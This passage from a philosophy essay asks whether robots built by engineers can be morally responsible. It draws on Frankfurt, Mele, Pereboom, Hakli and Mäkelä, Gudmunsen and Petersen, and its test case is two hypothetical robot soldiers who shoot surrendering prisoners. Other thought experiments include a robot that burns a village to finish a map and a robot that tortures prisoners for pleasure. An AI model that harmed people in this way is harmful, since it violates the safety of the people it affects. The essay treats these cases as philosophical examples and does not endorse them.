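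The argument applies to humans as well as robots. A's first principles came from a specification, and a human being's come from parents, genes and the first few years of life. If responsible agents must have chosen their first principles, then no one is responsible. Strawson accepts this result, though an obvious reply is that an argument leading to it must be wrong somewhere. An opponent of robot responsibility who believes that humans are responsible has to reject the result, and so cannot use the regress against A and B. If humans can be responsible without having chosen their first principles, the fact that a robot did not choose its own does not excuse it.

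Compatibilists reject the second step. They hold that people are responsible for what they do if they are free of constraints such as threats, compulsions and commands implanted under hypnosis, even if they are not responsible for their own character. Strawson agrees that people can have this kind of responsibility but says that most of them believe in another kind, "true" responsibility, which would make it at least intelligible that some people justly go to hell for ever. He reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years. Hartman answers in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense is more divided than this. Some ordinary ideas about luck and blame support the demand that responsible people must have created themselves, and others contradict it.

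Deserving hell is a high standard for moral responsibility. Someone can think that a soldier who shot prisoners deserves the resentment of their families, and perhaps prison, without thinking that anyone could deserve eternal torment. The regress does not rule out this more ordinary kind of blame. It does show that agents cannot choose all their goals from nothing, so any workable account of choosing one's own goals has to begin with desires the agent did not choose.

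### Endorsing a desire one did not choose

Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of this sort in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a handout for students. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. An agent's will is whichever desire produces action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for someone who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desires move them.

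Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates being addicted. The addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and acts on it anyway, so the addict's will is not free. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may be clever about finding the drug but has no preference about whether to be moved by the desire for it. For Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, even if they did not create that desire.

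A robot could meet this condition with desires that its makers built in. In *Designing People to Serve*, a chapter that defends making robots who enjoy doing our chores, Petersen argues that strong built-in desires leave a robot as free as we are. Hunger is built into people, but they can think about it and decide not to act on it, as Gandhi did when he fasted. Petersen supposes that a robot might crave mathematics or sculpture as much as people crave food. If the robot is a person, it too can reflect on the craving and perhaps reason itself out of it. If it reflects and is glad to be a sculptor, it is in the same position as a human sculptor who was always going to love carving.

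The makers gave B both a desire to be a soldier and a character that is pleased to have that desire. Frankfurt wrote that people exercise free will in *securing* agreement between their will and their second-order volitions, and that people may feel unfree if they realise that the agreement is only a happy chance. B's agreement was designed, so it was not chance, but B did not secure it. A secured its own agreement over several years, by giving up ways of life it found it did not want to want. Frankfurt's readers usually class him as a structural theorist, for whom only the present arrangement of desires matters, and on that reading A and B are equally free. If securing the agreement matters too, B still has to do so, though this might take only an afternoon of honest doubt about the army, ending in a decision to stay.

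### Purposes that come from a designer

Another objection is that a designed thing has no goals of its own to endorse, because its purposes belong to its designer. Torrance (2005), in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, describes a view that supports this objection. Even a single cell constantly keeps itself in existence by maintaining a boundary and exchanging materials with its surroundings, a process that one school of biologists calls autopoiesis, or self-creation. On this view, that activity gives an organism purposes of its own. An artefact is put together by outside designers, and saying that it is trying to do something is only a convenient way of describing it. A robot that is plainly a machine would therefore have no purposes in the sense that morality requires, and would have neither rights nor duties.

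Torrance calls this position the organic view in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, a longer version of the paper, and says that it "may not be correct" but deserves to be taken seriously.

Petersen suspects that the core of the argument is the idea that a function is not a thing's own if it came from someone else's design, and gives three replies. First, on this view, if God designed us, we would have no purposes of our own and would not be persons, and it would be very odd if our moral standing depended on whether creationism is true. Second, our parents are also external makers who brought about the conditions of our existence, yet we are still persons. Third, breeders deliberately produced Labrador retrievers that enjoy fetching, yet nobody who lives with one doubts that the wish to fetch is the dog's own, and the dog's life goes better when it can fetch.

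The appeal to parents is the weakest of the three, because parents mostly take whatever child they get. The other two are convincing against the claim that design in itself makes a creature's purposes somebody else's. They are less effective against the organic view as Torrance states it, because retrievers and human beings are organisms, whoever made them. Torrance explicitly sets aside artificial creatures with biological properties so rich that they should no longer be called machines. He distinguishes organisms from machines, and a designed being could be either.

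Petersen's separate answer to that version is that self-maintenance depends on what a system does, so a system without living cells could have it. He mentions the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids stairs and looks for its power source after a day's work. The Roomba shows that engineers can build the behaviour, but few people believe that it minds when its battery runs out, and it seems closer to Hubbard's thermostat than to a hungry dog.

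We are assuming that A and B are persons, so someone who accepts the organic view should say either that no machine could be like them or that the engineers have in effect built organisms. It would be inconsistent to grant that B is a person who cares about being a soldier but deny that it has any purposes of its own. B's makers may also have affected its responsibility, as people who manipulate others sometimes do, but that is a separate objection.

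### Autonomy as acting on reason

In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, to be autonomous is to govern oneself by rules arrived at through reason, which takes more than having goals and approving of them. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues from this idea that we need not fear machines with minds of their own, because a truly autonomous machine would do no wrong.

Hooker first distinguishes action from mere behaviour. Behaviour is action if we can explain it both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has a chemical explanation, and it would be silly to add that the mosquito weighed its options. Hiccups also have causes but no reasons. If someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups, though, we can explain this by what happens in their nerves and also by their reason, perhaps that they have often heard it works.

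A machine can act in this sense. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to stay away from water. An owner who can routinely talk to the robot like this may rationally regard it as an agent, even if they know its program well enough to predict everything it does.

Hooker argues that if a reason justifies an act for one agent, it justifies the same act for every agent to whom the reason applies. So an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted in the same way. Someone who lies for convenience cannot meet this requirement. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. In Hooker's view, the liar is both adopting a policy and not adopting it, and because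 such reasons contradict themselves, they cannot explain what the liar did, so the lie was not really an action. Hooker similarly treats murder as a violation of another agent's autonomy that the murderer could not consistently endorse. If all wrongdoing is incoherent in this way, none of it is autonomous.

In Hooker's view, makers can give a machine whatever tastes and ambitions they like, as long as these are ethical, and it will still be autonomous if it acts on coherent reasons. He points out that we get our own tastes and ambitions from nature and society. B's wish to enlist would therefore not prevent B from being autonomous.

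It is hard to accept that someone whose reasons are incoherent has not acted at all. A clerk who lies about a missed deadline to avoid a scolding perhaps could not consistently want everyone to lie in such circumstances, but it is easy to understand why the clerk lies. Hooker himself says that an agent's reasons need not be good, only coherent enough to explain the behaviour, and the clerk's reason does explain the lie.

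### Sidgwick's objection

In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), Sidgwick raised a related problem, complaining that Kant used "freedom" in two senses without noticing. People have "Good" or "Rational" freedom to the extent that they act as reason requires. They show "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom when they choose between good and evil, and show it just as much when they choose evil. Sidgwick thought the first sense natural enough, since we call people slaves of their appetites but never slaves of reason. But if people are free only to the extent that they act rationally, they do not freely choose to act irrationally, and we cannot blame them for it.

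Kant wanted to blame wrongdoers. He wrote that a thief can rightly say he could have left the theft undone, whatever bad habits led up to it. Sidgwick observed in 1888 that Kant relied on neutral freedom when he discussed responsibility, and on good freedom when he wanted to show that reason can move us without help from our inclinations. Brink (2024), in *Perfect Freedom*, traces the difficulty back to Karl Leonhard Reinhold in 1792. According to Walsh (2023), Kant published his first explicit treatment of free immoral action that same year.

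Brink defends a suggestion from the philosopher T. H. Green's lectures on Kant, that Kant should have identified the freedom needed for responsibility with the *capacity* to follow practical reason, not with following it well. Someone who ignores reason, someone who reasons badly and acts on a bad principle, and someone who does right can all have the same capacity. Brink equates this capacity with reasons-responsiveness, the ability to grasp reasons and act on them despite distraction and temptation. Responsible agents also need a fair opportunity to use this ability. We excuse people who lack the ability but not people who have it and fail to use it, since otherwise doing wrong would itself be an excuse.

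Hooker escapes Sidgwick's objection only by giving up responsibility. He argues that causes determine everything agents do, so instead of asking who is responsible, we should ask which upbringing, incentives, punishments or repairs would improve their conduct. This is consistent, but his kind of autonomy cannot help us decide whether a robot deserves blame. Engineers who build a robot that can choose its own goals also give it the ability to choose badly, and calling it autonomous only when it behaves well will not prevent that.

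### Four robots

Suppose a robot picks its goals with a random-number generator, and as a result decides to study mosses on Monday and to become a burglar on Tuesday. Neither its makers nor, in any useful sense, the robot itself chose these goals. Sparrow says that mere randomness gives no support to a claim of autonomy. Sidgwick used the name "Capricious Freedom" for the supposed power to act without a motive, an idea he said Kant clearly rejected. If the robot doesn't care which goals move it, it is also a wanton. It can still be to blame for the burglary, provided it understands what burglary does to people and could have ignored the number, just as we would blame a man who robbed a shop because a coin had come up heads.

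A second robot wants to map a coastline and can never want anything else, though it can choose its routes, tools and methods. Hubbard's test allows this if the robot cares about the map, and Frankfurt's account does too if the robot is glad that it cares. On Sparrow's definition it is not fully autonomous, because other people gave it its one end. It also lacks moral autonomy with respect to this goal. Suppose the people of a fishing village refuse to let it through, and it burns the village down. The robot could not have given up the map, but it could have gone round by boat. If it was able to recognize the harm to the villagers as a reason not to start the fire, and to act on that reason, it deserves blame. If its makers had given the map such weight that no other consideration could have stopped it, it lacked the ability that Brink requires and has a good excuse.

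A third robot revises its goals for reasons. It starts as a chemist, notices that it would rather explain results than obtain them, and takes up teaching. Some years later it wonders whether it likes explaining things or just likes having an audience. The robot always relies on some preferences while it questions others, and Strawson is right that it never chooses independently of all of them. But humans have no more choice over their goals than this. A is a robot of this kind, and it meets the conditions of Sparrow, Hubbard and Frankfurt.

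B can do the same but has never done so with its wish to enlist. Sparrow requires ends that result from reasoning, so by that standard B's wish is not yet fully its own, but Green and Brink require only the capacity for reasoning and a fair chance to use it. B had the capacity from the start. It had just one week before it enlisted, which was not much of a chance, but it had months before the shooting.

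The last robot understands that its prisoners are in pain and can explain why it is wrong to hurt them, but hurts them because it enjoys doing so. On Hooker's account, this is not action at all. People may restrain the robot without violating its autonomy, so long as they prevent no more than the wrongdoing, and a fully autonomous robot would agree to be switched off for repair. On Green's account, the robot is plainly to blame, because it has the capacity to follow reason and uses it to do harm. On Frankfurt's account, the robot's will is free if the robot is content to be cruel. If it is horrified by its pleasure and cannot resist it, its will is no freer than the unwilling addict's.

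Its makers could also have built a robot that hurts people in the same way but cannot treat anyone's pain as a reason to stop. That robot would be just as dangerous, but it could no more choose between good and evil than a shark can. A and B did have that choice. Both understood what the raised hands meant and had spent months as soldiers without shooting anyone who had surrendered.

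## Whether being designed removes responsibility

Engineers gave A and B the capacities that a moral agent needs. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, a 2016 conference paper, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this history may be enough to excuse a robot from responsibility, however capable it is.

Hakli and Mäkelä wanted to get past a familiar stalemate, in which critics name something that responsibility requires and robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next model. They therefore grant their imagined robot all such capacities. It is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and adopts the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They question only how it came to be like that.

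### The argument from engineering

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not act autonomously when it acts on a value or desire that it cannot get rid of, unless it arranged this for itself.
3. Engineers must give a robot at least one goal, since a robot without any would do nothing and would not even learn.
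4. The robot cannot get rid of the goals they give it.
5. Those goals guide what it learns, and so what it does later.
6. So the robot is not autonomous in what it does because of those goals, and is not morally responsible for it.

The second step comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a person's autonomy depends partly on their history. Mele calls a value practically unsheddable if a person's own psychology prevents them from giving it up or greatly weakening it, and from doing anything that would let them do so later. On his account, such a value is compelled, and it is not authentically the person's own unless they arranged the compulsion, as a smoker would if she paid a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes for good.

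For the third step, Hakli and Mäkelä have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behaviour to increase a score that its engineers defined. The program may surprise the engineers, but it learns to achieve a goal they chose.

Another argument against robot responsibility is based on an analogy with groups such as companies. A company's members create it for their own purposes, so perhaps they, and not the company, are responsible for what it does. But a company can act only through its members, who stay in control of it, whereas a robot eventually acts without anyone controlling it. An argument against robot responsibility must therefore rest on how the robot was made.

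Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's responsibility depends on how its choices are caused, not just on whether they have causes. They accept that genes and upbringing may determine human character too, but they think engineering is more like manipulation than like growing up. In 2016 they offered this cautiously, as an explanation of the common intuition that robots are not moral agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue more firmly that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, and that a robot cannot be even partly responsible for what it does in a team with humans.

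The fourth step is the doubtful one for A and B. In the 2016 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä describe the son of a domineering soldier, who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up almost everything he was raised to believe, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot changing like this, or getting bored with factory work and taking up mathematics. But A did something similar when it left the laboratory. B has never changed career, but it could drop its wish to be a soldier if it found good reason to. If robots like these are possible, then engineers can install a goal without making it impossible for the robot to give up.

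Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a robot which drops one goal must be relying on another, and so must have some underlying goal it cannot drop. That may be true of A, but it is also true of people, who cannot reason themselves out of minding pain. Nobody gave us this aversion on purpose, but that doesn't set us apart from robots, because Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that compulsion, as Mele defines it, doesn't require an agent to cause it. The argument would then imply that nobody is responsible, as Galen Strawson's regress of self-choice does. To excuse only robots, Hakli and Mäkelä have to show that engineering resembles manipulation in some way that growing up does not.

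### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example of manipulation involves two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it as Ann does of hers. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The difference must lie in how they came to have their values, he argues, because they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

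B's makers modelled it on A much as the brainwashers modelled Beth on Ann. But the brainwashers also destroyed Beth's own values, and B had no earlier values to destroy. Beth's friends can say what she used to care about and how appalled she would have been by the dean's plan. Nobody can say this about B, because it never had other values. And all of us, like B, got our first values without being asked.

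Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent that already has certain unsheddable values and reasons for identifying with them. The devil has not bypassed the agent's control over its own mind, because no agent existed beforehand to have any control, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä rely on this passage, and it does support their view of robots that cannot change. But the values in Mele's case are unsheddable, and B can shed its wish to be a soldier. The passage gives no reason to think that someone's first values are compelled merely because another person chose them.

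If B reconsiders the army, it will do so with values that its makers also supplied, and those values may well favour soldiering. A would reconsider with exactly the same values and would probably reach the same conclusion, so if B's values leave it too little room to change its mind, A has too little room as well.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about cases in which somebody planned a person's character before that person was born. Two especially well-known cases began as challenges to compatibilism.

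Mele's zygote argument is about a goddess called Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. So she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will one day decide after careful thought to do the thing that brings the event about. Ernie is sane and thoughtful, has excellent self-control and, as *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes Mele's description, has "no relevant compelled or coercively produced attitudes". The argument runs:

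1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, ordinary zygotes come about in a way that is no better for freedom and responsibility than the way Ernie's did.
3. So in a deterministic universe nobody is free or morally responsible.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument reaches a similar conclusion gradually. In each case, Professor Plum kills a person called White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists have proposed.

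- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can change the state of Plum's brain by something like radio. They press a button just before he starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances this leads him to kill White. He can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and the desire he acts on is not irresistible.
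- **Case 3.** Nobody programmed Plum, but his family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary man with an ordinary upbringing, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next. It should not matter, for example, whether Plum was programmed a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If Pereboom is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anybody else in such a world.

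If determinism is true, both arguments excuse the human soldiers in B's regiment as well as B, so neither is much use to someone who wants to excuse B and blame the soldiers. Compatibilists have to say where the arguments go wrong, and their answers apply to robots too. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) sorts these answers into two kinds, using labels from the philosopher Michael McKenna.

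The hard-line reply is that the designed or manipulated agent is responsible after all. As Gudmunsen reports, Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is what we are, not how we developed, and that a manipulator might even create a morally free agent. Gary Watson could not see why determination by a designer should threaten freedom more than determination by nature. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) defends the reply but admits that the judgment it rejects is attractive. Beth's case shows the difficulty most clearly. If, a week after the brainwashing, she misses her mother's funeral to finish a paper, a strict hard-liner has to blame her as much as they would blame Ann for doing the same, and I suspect few of her colleagues would.

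But that last judgment is about Beth, and people may judge Ernie differently. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support the zygote argument. Dwayne Moore, by contrast, argues that the leading hard-line replies to manipulation arguments fail, including those of McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson, who hold that we should consider how things look to the agent.

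Philosophers who give a soft-line reply argue that the agent in the story has an excuse that ordinary people lack. Markus Schlosser replies this way to the zygote argument, rejecting its second premise. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a soft-line reply to Case 1 alone, arguing that such direct interference prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. Other critics do not fit neatly under either label. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) distinguishes four readings of Mele's argument and rejects them all. Huoranszki argues in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that having no control over one's own zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

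John Martin Fischer thinks that in Case 1 the process that leads to the killing is not really Plum's own. In Case 2 the neuroscientists gave Plum his way of reasoning, but Fischer holds him responsible because it is the only one he has ever had, and so it is his. Fischer's view explains why Beth's case seems so much worse than Ernie's. It also implies that B is responsible, as Ernie and the Plum of Case 2 are. B has a weaker excuse than either of them, because its makers planned a career for it, not a killing.

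### Which theories let a designed agent be responsible

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how severely they limit the ways engineers could make such an agent. The 2023 thesis describes the main theories, which can each be applied to a robot.

Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, are the most permissive. On these accounts, engineers would have to give the robot the right psychology, which might be extremely difficult, but how they did so would not affect the robot's responsibility.

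Fischer's account makes responsibility depend partly on the agent's history, and it also requires that the agent's way of making decisions be its own. Engineers could meet this requirement by giving a robot its character at the start and then leaving it alone. If they rewrote its values a year later because it had become a pacifist, the robot would be in Beth's position.

Mele's account rules out the same rewriting, as well as the installation of values the robot can never shed. But according to Gudmunsen, Mele expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible, since Ernie's zygote does not differ in any important way from other zygotes in a deterministic universe. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because their case against robots depends on Mele's theory, and Mele does not think compatibilists should excuse people merely because somebody designed them.

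Libertarian incompatibilists will want some of a robot's choices to be undetermined, so engineers would have to design it that way. This may be impossible, but if evolution produced brains that make undetermined choices, it is not obvious why engineers could never build a robot that does. Incompatibilists who are sceptics about responsibility would blame neither robots nor human beings, so the claim about every mainstream theory can only cover theories on which human beings are sometimes responsible.

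The most demanding theories give a soft-line reply to design cases as well as to brainwashing. Robyn Repko Waller, for instance, holds that people deserve less blame for an action if somebody else effectively intended them to do it and intervened to bring it about, as Diana did with Ernie. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for an action's causal source, the earlier factor whose presence or absence correlates most reliably with the action across a range of circumstances. If someone decides to go home, the decision is normally the source of their going, since they would have stayed out if they had decided to. But if a kidnapper was going to take them home whatever they decided, the kidnapper is the source.

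In the thesis, Gudmunsen adopts a version of this view on which only other agents can undermine someone's responsibility by being the source of what that person does. The amendment deals with an objection from Hannah Tierney and David Glick. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and the pothole is the causal source of the crash. The driver is still to blame, and on the amended view this is because the pothole is not an agent.

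This is probably the best answer Hakli and Mäkelä could give to the 2025 article, because it identifies a way in which designed agents generally differ from us. Parents and teachers influence children, but they are not usually the causal source of most of what those children do as adults. Designers often are the source of what their creations do, because if they had wanted something else, they would have built something that behaved differently. In the thesis, Gudmunsen concludes that most designed agents would not be responsible, and that engineers who want a responsible robot should let it evolve, so that natural forces are the source of its actions. Even this falls short of Hakli and Mäkelä's general claim, since engineers would still have built the world in which the robot evolved.

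The restriction to agents leads to some odd results. Mele imagines that Beth acquired Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field, with no dean involved, and thinks she would be no more autonomous than if she had been brainwashed. Gudmunsen disagrees, and accepts that Beth could be responsible after the accident but not after the brainwashing. Yet in both versions she has lost everything she used to care about through no choice of her own, and it would be harsh to blame her for missing the funeral in one version and excuse her in the other.

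### A duplicate and two probes

Petersen has a more direct argument that origins do not matter. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person to almost any specification. He also imagines that after hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has produced humans who do not enjoy tobacco and are born with much stronger desires to pursue art or science. It would be very odd to call these people less free than we are. But the Person-o-Matic could build a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate is not, then freedom depends on how someone came to exist, even when the result is exactly the same.

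Petersen finds this very hard to accept. He suspects that it appeals to people because they are thinking of brainwashing, in which the victim already has contrary desires. A defender of a history-sensitive account could reply that he has only described their view and called it implausible. But the defender still needs to explain why it should matter, decades later, that one person's original desires came from a machine. That seems hard to do, because the evolved person and the duplicate can both go on to have friends, failures and changes of heart, and neither chose the desires they started with.

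The argument works well for A, which began with a temperament and then lived a life. It works less well for B, which was created without having lived one. A human as mature as B has normally had about twenty years to try things out. The Person-o-Matic could not give B those years by copying molecules, though it could give B false memories of them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe two robots that differ in how they acquired their values. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first thought on waking is to fly into the Sun. During the three-day flight, it will revise its scientific theories and adjust its sensors until it dissolves. Its makers designed every part of it for this mission and gave it values to match. It knows this, approves, and believes that it has chosen freely. Second Probe is the child of robot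 parents, who love it and send it to a robot school. It starts with childish values, matures slowly and eventually decides to be a solar scientist. When it sets off for the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories, and it reasons in essentially the same way.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that Second Probe chose more autonomously than Sun Probe and arguably has "a fuller responsibility for and ownership of its choice", because it had years to consider other ways of living and Sun Probe had none. They recommend that designers give such beings time to explore other values. They also say that Sun Probe is the hardest of their cases to assess, and that there may be something beautiful about a being so well suited to what it does.

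A and B differ in much the same way as the probes, and A's responsibility for its career does seem "fuller", because A knew what it was giving up. But it does not follow that Sun Probe has no responsibility at all. Sun Probe also wrongs nobody by flying into the Sun. Having tried both science and the army helps in choosing well between them, but it is not necessary for seeing that one should not shoot a soldier whose hands are up.

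People may be readier to blame A partly because it has changed its mind about important things before, which is good evidence that it can. For B we have only the makers' specification. In real life this would be an excellent reason for caution, since specifications are often wrong. But the example stipulates that B has the same ability as A, so this evidence gives us no reason to blame A more than B.

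B's lack of a youth is also a separate issue from its having makers. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble a robot exactly like B, which then enlists. On the view in Gudmunsen's thesis, this robot lacks B's excuse because nobody designed it. On Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, it owns its career no more than B does, since it has explored no more of life. Their view seems more plausible to me. If the scrapyard robot later shot prisoners, the prisoners' families would have no more reason to resent it than to resent B. They might well be angrier with B's makers than with the lightning, but that anger wouldn't be directed at B.

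### When the makers leave the goal open

If B's makers chose its career, A's makers may have indirectly chosen A's too, since they decided how curious and patient it would be. With a different temperament, A might have stayed in the laboratory.

Gudmunsen doubts that designers can leave an agent free. They still have to give it a brain to think with and eyes to see with, and their design determines whether it can fly or live underwater. In Gudmunsen's view, the details of whatever it does still trace back to the design, even if the designers meant to leave it free.

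But this confuses what limits a choice with what settles it. A's makers may be the reason it cannot become a deep-sea diver, but that does not explain why it preferred the army to teaching. On Gudmunsen's own account, being able to trace an action back to somebody is also not enough to make that person its source. Parents' actions are necessary for everything their children do, yet Gudmunsen denies that parents are the causal source of their children's actions merely because they conceived them. The same test supports treating A as the source of its enlistment. A's enlistment depended on its temperament, but also on how the laboratory treated it, what it thought of its pupils and whom it happened to meet. Given these other influences, no decision by the engineers reliably led to A's enlisting. A's enlisting did, however, go reliably with its own final judgment that it wanted to enlist.

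Gudmunsen's definition of design supports the same conclusion. To design something is to make or alter it so that it has a function, and that function must explain a reasonable amount of what the thing does. A geneticist who edits one gene in an embryo to prevent cancer has not designed the person who grows from it, because resistance to cancer explains very little of what that person will do. A's makers certainly designed A. But if A's function was to choose a life for itself, that function does not explain why it chose this particular life. B's function fully explains why it enlisted.

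Now suppose that A's makers ran a perfect simulation before they switched A on, and saw that A would enlist. If they had already settled the design and would have built A anyway, their knowledge made no difference to anything A did or could do. A mother may know her son well enough to be certain he will join the navy, but the decision is still his.

It would be different if A's designers had simulated a thousand temperaments, seen which career each led to, and given A this one because it led to the army. They would then be in Diana's position. A would go through the same years and the same doubts as before, but if this temperament had led to teaching, the designers would have picked another. Their choice would be reliably linked to A's enlistment, so they would have a good claim to be its causal source. On Waller's account too, A would deserve less praise or blame for enlisting, because somebody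 effectively intended it and brought it about.

Fischer thinks that a creator's intentions in the distant past cannot affect what the created person deserves. He asks why Ernie would be any more responsible if Diana had made him, exactly as he is, by accident. Gudmunsen agrees that intentions are not what matters, but he concludes that Diana has manipulated Mary even if she only foresees, and does not plan, that the pregnancy will also lead Mary to do something twenty years later. That seems too strong. A teacher who lends a pupil a book, knowing that it will turn her into a chemist, has not manipulated her. She becomes a chemist because of how she responds to the book, whether he hoped for this or merely expected it.

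The makers' foresight does affect their own responsibility. If they picked A from a thousand candidates to get a soldier, and let it believe that its future was open, A has a serious complaint against them. But that complaint would hardly excuse A for killing or wounding the soldiers it shot.

### Whether A and B deserve the same blame

On a structural account, A and B are equally to blame. More surprisingly, several history-sensitive accounts also imply the same verdict for both. On Fischer's account, both are responsible because nobody replaced the character either began with. On Mele's conditions, neither's wish to be a soldier is compelled, because both could drop it. Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse both, because A's later choices grew out of goals that engineers gave it, and a few years in a classroom would not change that.

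The accounts by Waller, by Deery and Nahmias, by Schwitzgebel and Garza, and in Gudmunsen's thesis do distinguish A from B, most clearly in their enlistments. A chose to be a soldier, but B's makers made that choice for B. By the causal-source test, the makers are the source of B's enlistment, because B would have become a nurse if they had wanted one.

Waller's condition does not excuse the shootings, however, because B's makers wanted a soldier and did not intend the killing of prisoners. Their specification did not reliably lead to it either, since B had served for months with the same character without killing any prisoners. Someone who follows Gudmunsen's thesis could object that the makers chose all of B's values, and that if they are the source of most of its actions, B is not a responsible agent. This objection would be strong if B had shot the prisoners on its first day. But the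 longer B lives among other soldiers, the more its conduct depends on what it has seen and concluded, and the less on the specification.

So design does not excuse either robot for the shooting. A is more fully responsible for having become a soldier, and if B had come to hate the army and deserted, we would have good reason to go easy on it, because it never had a proper chance to choose. But a soldier can know that prisoners must not be shot without having freely chosen the army. We blame human conscripts who shoot prisoners, even though they did not choose the army either.

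## Robots made to want what their makers want

B's makers chose its career but also gave it the ability to change its mind. They could instead have built a robot that wants only to serve them. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) calls an artificial being a willing servant if its makers create it to satisfy people's desires or follow their orders, and it wants to do this and has no contrary desires. A butler who works only for the wages is not a willing servant in this sense, because he would stop if he won the lottery.

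A is at the other extreme from a willing servant, which already knows what it wants. A's makers left it to find out what it wanted, and they would have had no grounds for complaint if it had taken up poetry or refused all work. If a willing servant is happy, it is hard to say who has lost anything by its creation, and philosophers who think it wrong to build one disagree about why. Their disagreement also bears on whether the servant can be blamed for what it does, because its makers may have withheld something that responsible agents need.

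### The buttons on the Person-o-Matic

Petersen defends willing servants by considering the buttons on the Person-o-Matic, his imaginary person-making machine. The machine can make each kind of person from flesh or metal, and he argues that the material makes no moral difference.

The first buttons make a typical person, in either an organic or a metal version. For the organic version, the machine assembles an embryo from a couple's DNA and grows it in an artificial womb. It is hard to see why this would be wrong if in vitro fertilisation and surrogacy are not, though many people would find it distasteful. The metal version has interests much like ours and learns from its upbringing as a child does.

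The next row is for enhanced people, who resist disease, dislike tobacco, or love sculpture and mathematics. Parents and teachers already work hard to produce such tastes, so Petersen finds it odd to object when someone has them from birth. But if somebody orders a person with a passion for curing cancer, that person will spend their life doing what others wanted done, which is already close to servitude.

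In Petersen's thought experiment, another button makes a person who enjoys nothing more than making others happy. The last row makes people with narrower passions, such as driving passengers safely across town, looking after two particular children, or washing and folding laundry. Petersen admits that our intuitive objections are strongest here. Still, if a sculptor's inborn craving to carve does not make her unfree, an equally strong craving to do laundry should not make a robot unfree.

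The sequence makes it hard to say where the wrong begins, but the makers' reason for choosing a desire changes along the way. Parents who hope for a musical child usually hope that the child will enjoy music, whereas nobody orders a laundry robot for the robot's sake.

Petersen replies that this matters only if we use the robot merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids. The robot washes our shirts because it wants to, so it pursues its own ends while serving ours. Petersen adds that if we ran out of laundry, we would have a duty to find the robot some dirty clothes.

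Another worry is that a life of laundry is unfulfilling. John Stuart Mill distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones, and said we can tell which are higher by asking people who have experienced both. Petersen points out that a laundry robot might see a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer the laundry. It might also enjoy both, and turn to Shakespeare after doing enough laundry for the day. Petersen also responds to the worry that such robots would teach us to expect the same service from everybody. He answers that knowing some people like haggis doesn't make us assume everyone does.

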